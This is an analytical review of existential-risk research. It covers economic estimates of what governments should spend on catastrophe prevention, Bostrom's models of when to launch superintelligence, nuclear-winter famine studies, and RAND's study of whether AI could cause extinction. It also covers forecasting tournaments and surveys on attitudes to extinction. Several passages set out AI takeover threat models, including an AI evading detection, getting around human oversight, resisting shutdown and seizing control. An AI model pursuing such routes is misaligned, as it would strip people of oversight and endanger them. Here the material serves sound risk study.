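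*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes two ways to estimate how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Economists can ask them, which is common in Europe, or observe what they do. American agencies rely mainly on how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs.

The $11.8 million figure comes from people's choices about small risks, not from what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death, so economists have to extrapolate when they apply it to large risks. It also depends only on individual risk. Removing a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for each of 330 million Americans is worth about $3.9 trillion, whether the hazard is falling downstairs or a pathogen that would leave no survivors. Therefore, if only the interests of living people count, this kind of cost-benefit analysis is a good test of how much a government should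 spend on preventing human extinction.

### Shulman and Thornley on catastrophe prevention

Shulman and Thornley think those interests are enough to justify a large increase in spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. Because the world population is below 9 billion, an average person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over a decade is at least five-ninths of 1.85%. After allowing for Americans who will die of something else first, they put the average American's risk over the decade at 1%, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

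They then consider a set of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (× 5/9) | 0.055 percentage points |
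| American lives saved on average (× 330 million) | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting for ten years at 7% | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans now alive (80%) | $517 billion |

Several of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the government's lowest value of life and highest discount rate, and they leave out everyone outside the United States. They think the risk would more likely fall by 0.5 percentage points. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

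The calculation depends most on the 0.1-point cut in risk. Measures costing $400 billion would have to cut the risk by at least about 0.06 points to break even. Shulman and Thornley support their figure by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. The 17% is also less reliable than it looks, because Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are estimates of *existential* catastrophe. An AI-backed dictatorship that lasted for ever would count as one without killing 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley point out the opposite error for pandemics, which could kill 5 billion people without being existential.

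When their recommendations differ from those of someone mainly worried about extinction, the difference resembles that between hazards A and B. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a cost-effective way to save living people but a less efficient way to protect the species. A government guided by individual risk would give it a higher priority than one guided by species-level risk.

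Self-interest alone probably doesn't justify building refuges. At $11.8 million per life, the ten lives that the imaginary refuge would save are worth $118 million, and a refuge able to restart civilisation would probably cost far more. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments also count what citizens would pay out of moral concern. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

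They argue that this modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations, because the best measures are justified under both policies and each additional measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe if it does. Safer research could halve the first probability, and monitoring could halve the second. Either measure alone reduces the risk from 1% to 0.5%, but adding the other reduces it by only 0.25 percentage points more.

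Few people have a selfish reason to campaign for these measures, even if everybody would benefit, because a campaigner puts in much of the effort and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley think people who care about future generations should do this campaigning.

### Jones on spending against AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. That is the total for protecting the rest of a person's life, so it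 would be spread over the years before the danger arrives.

How much people should spend on reducing the risk depends on how effective the spending would be. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption, and the model gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

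| Change to the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people, equal in number to those alive today, also count | 29.5% |

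Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. But in a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, a selfish population in the model would spend nothing to reduce a 0.1% risk of human extinction from AI, even though the expected death toll would be 8.2 million.

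Shulman and Thornley would spend money on a risk reduction of the same size, mainly because they expect more from each dollar. They think $400 billion could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, whereas in Jones's baseline a full year of American GDP, roughly $28 trillion, reduces it by 0.25. The first estimate implies nearly 30 times as much risk reduction per dollar. Part of the gap may be real, since waste-water monitoring and AI safety research are different interventions. But neither figure comes from data on how spending has reduced such a risk, and these figures affect the results at least as much as the value of a life does.

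Economists usually discount benefits that arrive later, partly because people may not live to enjoy them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models individual mortality and extinction as separate reasons to discount. A selfish person has both reasons, while someone who cares as much about descendants as about themselves has only the second. The paper's subtitle states an awkward consequence: "Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It". If humanity is unlikely to last, surviving this decade's danger adds less to its expected future.

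AI could also bring benefits, and in lecture slides Jones (2025) summarises his earlier work on how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for them. If AI made the economy grow by 10% a year, people with a fairly high tolerance for risk would accept a one-time 33% chance of extinction. More cautious people, for whom additional wealth quickly loses its value, would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even the cautious would accept about 25%, because longer life is the same kind of benefit as the one at stake and doesn't lose value the way additional wealth does. Jones explains that whether people die from cancer or from AI, it is "just total risk that matters".

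### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to species-level risk, but he deliberately sets it aside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when developers should launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive matter. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others have made. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

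In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately increases life expectancy if

(1 − probability of failure) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any probability of failure below about 97%. The cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 more years, it would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

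Developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and the risk of failure falls by a fixed percentage each year. At a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, one year's delay removes about 5 points of risk and costs 2.5% of lives, so it is worth waiting. As the risk falls, so does the gain from another year. Life expectancy is highest if developers launch when the risk has fallen to

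(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. With progress of 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. With 50% a year it is about 3%. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to get there.

Some results from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, for a starting risk of 50%:

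| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| Later years count less (3% discount rate) | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 3.2 years |
| The same, and additional years have diminishing value | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 3.6 years |

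Waiting is most attractive when progress happens at a moderate speed. If progress is very slow, people die while little improves, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished and a long wait is unnecessary.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point, then pausing briefly, for months or a few years, before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly organised pause could move the work to less cooperative states or into military programmes, or become permanent. He says the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

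The best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people have little time to wait, and poor people have less to lose, so they should prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. This further limits the claim that all people share an interest in the same action, even when everyone is exposed to the same event.

### The same delay, judged for the species

In 2003, Bostrom himself reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile, provided it lowers existential risk. This is because waiting exposes a person to the chance of dying in the meantime, but exposes the species only to the chance that something else ends humanity first.

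Suppose other hazards have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, a successful launch would remove them, and the future is so valuable that present lives hardly affect the total. The launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Developers should then wait nearly 38 years, until the risk is about 0.9%, instead of nine years, when it is 19%. At Bostrom's death rate, about three-fifths of the people now alive would be dead by then.

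*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares background risk with the risk of launching AGI. Binder found, to his surprise, that launch risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. In his model, selfish people who value their own survival should accept still larger risks. He drew the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, since such people might respond by launching AGI sooner.

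McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also considers the total risk to the species. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence might reduce, such as engineered pathogens. McAleese concludes that delay tends to help if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. This comparison leaves out the roughly 62 million people who die of ordinary causes each year, whose deaths are the main reason for haste in Bostrom's model.

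### Objections to Bostrom's model

Many readers objected to the choice of whose interests count. One commenter on LessWrong compared it to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and are indifferent to killing other people. The commenter added that earlier generations, using the same reasoning, would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably brought about extinction long ago. Bostrom, who doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, replied to a similar objection that it may be one part of a more plausible, complex view and is therefore worth examining separately.

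Another commenter was not persuaded, even leaving future generations aside, by combining a person-affecting view with such a narrow measure of welfare, because people usually have wishes that a count of life-years misses, such as wanting their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He admitted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had not done. This is a serious gap because, on Samuel Scheffler's account of why the living need successors, that wish is central to how people value their own lives.

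The simple model has a further problem if, as Bostrom suggests in a footnote, the probability of failure more generally stands for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and extend the lives of the other 3% would then count the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody and a 3% chance of saving everybody, because the average individual risk is identical. Most people would see the first launch as mass murder for the benefit of a minority, while the second at least treats everyone alike. But the first is far better for the survival of the species, since about 246 million people would live. Bostrom's later models add diminishing returns to long life and discuss priority for the worst off, which would address some of the unfairness.

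The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the likely effect of Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes of his chances of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse kills him. By Bostrom's reasoning, he should be less patient than a younger person with the same beliefs. But Bostrom also acknowledges that people disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and old age is no reason to hurry for someone who expects it to kill him.

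## Models and forecasts of whether a hazard could kill everyone

In their calculations, Jones assumed a 1% risk of extinction from AI, and Bostrom assumed a 50% risk that a launch of superintelligence would fail. To estimate such a risk from evidence, a researcher has to work out whether a hazard could reach the last survivors.

In 2022 the US Congress passed an act requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risk. In an assessment written at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use "global catastrophic risk" for incidents that could set civilisation back worldwide and "existential risk" for those that could cause human extinction. Their definition of existential risk is narrower than Bostrom's.

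### Four conditions for extinction

A hazard that kills people can end the species only if it meets four conditions:

- Reach: it gets to every group of people, including those on remote islands, in polar stations and on submarines.
- Lethality: it kills almost everyone it reaches, or leaves them infertile.
- Persistence: it lasts longer than people can shelter from it.
- Failure to recover: the remaining people can't feed themselves, find each other and raise children.

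If a hazard reaches a share *r* of the world's 8.2 billion people and kills a share *k* of those it reaches, the number of survivors is

8.2 billion × (1 − *rk*)

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.99994%.

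That figure may make recovery look easier than it would be. If the survivors were scattered at random, a town of 20,000 would have two of them, perhaps both elderly. An island of 5,000 that the pathogen never reached would have far fewer survivors in total, but they would still be a working community with farmers, nurses and children. A hazard that misses a few places is therefore less dangerous to the species than one that reaches everywhere and spares the same number of people at random.

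People have survived enormous losses. According to one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Newer evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humanity, although researchers once thought it had.

### Nuclear war: from fallout to famine

The signatories of the 1955 Manifesto feared that fallout might spread far enough to kill everyone. But most of the dangerous particles come down near the explosions or downwind of them, and their radioactivity fades quickly. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. People who stay in a good shelter for two weeks avoid most of the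 dose. Vermeer adds that the world does not have enough warheads to irradiate all its usable farmland.

In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan and Owen Toon, described a different way for a nuclear war to harm people far from any target, which they called nuclear winter. In their model, smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, and temperatures in the middle of the continents fell far below freezing within weeks. In a companion paper, a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

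The 1983 model left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model a few years later, they found much less cooling and thought extinction very improbable. More recent models again give a severe result, mainly because the cooling lasts longer. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out.

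In the most detailed recent study, Xia and colleagues (2022), a team that includes Toon, estimate how many people would starve. They start from an assumed quantity of soot and use a climate model to calculate changes in temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They put these changes into models of fisheries and of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and convert the results into the calories available in each country. They assume international trade in food stops. For the results below, they also assume that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock and that each country keeps as many people alive as its food allows.

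| War | Warheads and yield | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
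| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

In each of these wars, hunger kills many more people than the explosions, and most of the hungry live in countries that nobody attacked. The soot therefore meets the condition of reach. In the largest war, calories from crops fall by around 90% after three or four years, and most countries can keep less than a quarter of their people alive.

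But the largest war does not come close to killing everyone. The study covers countries that had 6.7 billion people in 2010, so between 1 and 1.4 billion would be alive after two years, depending on how far the direct deaths overlap with the famine deaths. That is about the world's population in the early nineteenth century. Australia could feed its population because its wheat does well in the model, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, though both would probably receive refugees. The climate effects peak in the first few years and last about a decade.

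The projected death toll also depends on political assumptions about how survivors trade, use and share food. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people would starve if trade stopped. There would be enough food for everyone if people instead ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, though such cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war.

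Scientists disagree most about the soot. Reisner and colleagues predict that burning cities would produce less of it and spread it less widely than Xia and colleagues assume. Xia and colleagues point to large forest fires in Canada and Australia, whose smoke rose into the stratosphere and travelled around the world. This is good evidence that soot can rise as their model requires, but weak evidence about the quantity. The fires released at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the largest war in the study would release 7,500 times as much.

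Nuclear war is less likely to cause a global famine if Reisner's team is right, and could kill most of humanity but still leave a large population if Xia's team is right. Neither result supports the claim in Russell's broadcast that a war with hydrogen bombs was quite likely to end the human race. Extinction would also require the survivors to fail to recover, which no crop model covers. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would severely weaken humanity's ability to respond to later threats, such as an asteroid that a damaged world lacked the resources to divert.

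### Engineered pathogens

To cause human extinction, a natural pandemic would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how one could do this. Infectious disease played a part in only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

Someone designing a pathogen could try to overcome these limits. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" scenario in which an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill, so quarantine comes too late. In a "wildfire" scenario, one or more fast-moving diseases cause food, water, power and policing to fail, and these failures kill people whom the disease does not. Both scenarios could lead to the collapse of civilisation, but neither explains how people isolated before the outbreak would die. Mirror bacteria might reach these people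 too.

Expert estimates of biological risk differ greatly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the likelihood that a bioweapon alone would cause extinction "extremely low", whereas Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 3%. Ord's estimate covers more than extinction, but the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that it is too high.

### RAND's study of extinction by AI

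In May 2025 Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They examined three means an AI might use.

Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely dispersed. Even fires in the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

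The RAND team reached no firm conclusion about whether AI could use pathogens to cause human extinction, saying they "cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. They thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly 100% of the people infected, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find and kill those people some other way.

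The third means was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave nowhere habitable. These gases would satisfy all four conditions, since they would spread everywhere, make survival impossible and last too long for anyone to wait in a shelter. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear what AI would contribute, since a government could in principle make the gases without it. Whoever made them would have to hide a very large industrial programme from international monitoring.

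According to the team, an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep working after the people who maintain it are dead

An AI that tried to kill everyone with pathogens would first need robots that could run the power stations and data centres it depends on. Otherwise it would probably stop working as the staff died, long before it could hunt down the last isolated communities.

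*Here's how AI could kill us all*, Axios's September 2026 overview of AI risk, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also points to recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously. Those cases are evidence about whether an AI might deceive people or break into computer systems, but they reveal little about whether it could keep running without human maintenance.

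### Hazards that pursue survivors

Unlike a cloud of soot, an adversary can notice that an island has survived and attack it another way. An adversary therefore makes the four conditions depend on each other. If a physical hazard had a 1 in 10 chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, its chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 10,000. Someone who deliberately worked on each condition in turn might succeed much more often.

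The RAND team considered combinations of hazards. A pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people to cause extinction if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. A small surviving population could also die out in the next natural disaster. So the finding that no single nuclear war would kill everyone is less reassuring if an attacker also has other weapons.

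Intent also makes historical evidence less useful, because a capable adversary, unlike an asteroid, would choose an attack its opponents had not prepared for. Its victims would adapt too, and an attack that takes years gives them time to discover it. The RAND team concluded that extinction by any of its three means would be implausible unless someone was deliberately seeking it, and that even then the attacker would have to overcome major constraints.

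ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a route that requires no such intention. An AI with superhuman planning ability might treat human oversight as an obstacle, get around it, and then alter the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose. People would die because the AI was indifferent to them. Humans have exterminated other species in a similar way, by clearing forests to grow food. RAND's conclusion about intent covers nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases, so it doesn't rule out an accidental route by other means.

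This limitation was central to the reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such risks. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that a future AI would have no reason to confine itself to three methods, and that people cannot predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. It also argues that RAND was wrong to focus on killing, because an AI could take control first and kill people later, if it wanted to. Taking control might require relatively few deaths. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants.

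Rotterdam shows how few deaths it can take to subdue a country. But the German army was already in the Netherlands, and most Dutch people survived the occupation. The Observatory's argument gets from control to extinction only if the AI can enforce its rule physically and then kills its subjects or lets them die. Commenters on the reply asked for a concrete strategy and pointed out that losing control would not make nuclear weapons more lethal. One response was that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, and could take as long as it needed.

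The two sides disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. Vermeer's team asks for a mechanism it can check against the number of warheads or the lethality of a pathogen. The Observatory considers this unreasonable when the adversary may invent something new, and it admits that calculation could do little to prove or disprove its own scenario. On the evidence so far, RAND has shown that extinction by known means would be very difficult, but not how likely a much more capable AI is to find other means. The Observatory has not shown that such an AI would find them.

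Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also treat loss of control as the central danger. They compare it with two older risks of an arms race, being overtaken by a rival and starting a war, and argue that loss of control could endanger human survival because superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. A gap that large might leave people unable to resist, but frogs have survived alongside people, so human survival would depend on what the superintelligence did with its power.

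Other writers expect harm to spread through the systems that people depend on. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, argues that comparing AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear war is misleading, and that the slow, uncertain disruptions of a nuclear winter are a better comparison. On this view, researchers need to ask which systems would fail, in which countries, and how people would respond, much as Xia and colleagues do for soot. Nobody has yet modelled those steps for AI in similar detail.

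### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

When models can't estimate a risk, researchers ask people for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting near-term events. The participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them.

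The tournament asked separately about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. The second definition is slightly looser than the end of the species, because Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could recover. The overall figures in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the tournament's figures for AI and nuclear war were these:

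| Median probability by 2100 | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 6% | 9% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 3% | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 4% | 0.074% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause human extinction. The hypothetical hazards A and B show the same reversal in the arithmetic of individual and species-level risk. Experts ranked AI as the most likely cause of both outcomes.

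Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely forecasters think a catastrophe would be to kill everyone. It is rough because a ratio of two medians may not match any one person's beliefs. For nuclear war, the ratio is about 1 in 15 for experts and 1 in 54 for superforecasters. For AI, it is 1 in 4 for experts and roughly 1 in 6 for superforecasters.

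By these numbers, most forecasters would describe nuclear war as a threat to hundreds of millions of people but stop well short of calling it a threat to the species. Calling AI a threat to the species fits their view better, since they give extinction a substantial share of the risk, though both groups think an AI catastrophe would more probably leave survivors. The comparison is awkward for people who warn about AI, because the low extinction figure for nuclear war agrees with detailed climate and crop models, while the higher figure for AI rests mostly on arguments about systems that nobody has built.

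The tournament's organisers asked about pathogens in separate surveys before and after the main event. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.8%. Only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey, and some of the experts had been recruited because they studied catastrophic risk, so their answers are poor evidence of what biologists in general believe.

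Other estimates are higher but often measure something broader. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, a total that includes disasters people survive. In a 2008 survey, specialists in global catastrophic risk gave a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100, three times the expert figure in the tournament. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that both estimates are subjective and that future technology accounts for most of the risk in each. The much larger survey of AI researchers had no question about extinction alone, so its results can't go in the table.

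Newer statements have not narrowed the range. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an expert complains that the questions in a survey about the future assume humans will still exist. The expert thinks that extinction or complete loss of power to AI could be more likely than not, either through a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of human influence. The tournament would count extinction and loss of power very differently, since powerless people are still alive. Axios, in its 2026 overview of such estimates, quotes the view that people who give them are "just giving you their gut feeling".

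### Why nobody can score the forecasts

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against past cases, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can look back at hundreds of days given a 30% chance of rain and see whether it rained on about 30% of them. The extinctions of other species are a poor guide, because none of those species had agriculture, medicine or nuclear weapons. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it.

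Humanity's survival so far provides some evidence about natural hazards. One team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites used how long the genus *Homo* has existed to estimate that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. Over 75 years that is less than 1 in 11,000, over a hundred times smaller than the superforecasters' estimate of 1% for all causes. The survival record contains almost no years with nuclear weapons and none with superintelligence. The researcher Seth Baum also warns that it does not reflect the weaknesses of modern civilisation, which depends on supply chains that early humans did not have.

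Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the argument either. The experts gave that outcome a 94% probability and the superforecasters 99%, so someone who began by thinking the two groups equally credible should then favor the superforecasters by odds of only 99 to 94, or about 1.05 to 1. Humanity would have to survive about 58 such periods, each with the same risk, for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

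The tournament's organisers also asked participants to predict what others would forecast, and scored those predictions. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody can resolve. There is some evidence that people who do well at it also forecast well over short periods. Nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts for 2100, and the members of a group can predict each other's forecasts correctly even if those forecasts are all wrong.

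Researchers can at least check the participants' shorter-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more, which is a reason to be wary of their lower estimates of AI risk. This does not justify adopting the experts' estimates, because faster progress does not mean that the resulting systems would kill everyone.

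*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's account of the same check, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so outsiders cannot use that accuracy to decide whose view of extinction deserves more weight. Simple rules, such as extending a trend, also did well, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones. This supports using medians like those in the table, though only for the kinds of question that have been resolved.

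In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The answers can test some of the steps that each side expects to come before a catastrophe, but not the forecast of catastrophe itself.

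## Experiments and surveys on how people respond

Psychologists can measure how people respond to warnings of human extinction without knowing whether the warnings are true. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% thought it would. On scales from 1 to 7, participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (6.0 on average) and leaned towards funding that work ahead of areas such as education and health care (5.4). Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51).

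These answers don't show what people object to, because most of them imagine extinction as both the end of the species and eight billion deaths. To separate the two, the researchers used Derek Parfit's comparison.

### Killing 80% of people, or everyone

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would see a greater difference between the first two than between the last two. Philosophers often cited this prediction, but nobody had tested it before Schubert's team did, according to his blog post about the results, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Practical Ethics, 2019). The team replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because the word "peace" has pleasant associations, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the middle death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem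 more plausible.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then judged which difference was greater in terms of badness. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%. Each participant saw one of five versions:

- Control: the three outcomes, with no further comment.
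- Zebras: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers chose zebras because their extinction would hardly affect people.
- Sterilisation: the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- Long-term prompt: a short text asks participants to consider the long-term consequences. It says that humanity could still have a long future after losing most of its members, but not after extinction.
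- Very good future: unless everyone dies, humanity goes on for a very long time without war, crime or depression, after a period of recovery if necessary.

The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
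| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term prompt | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

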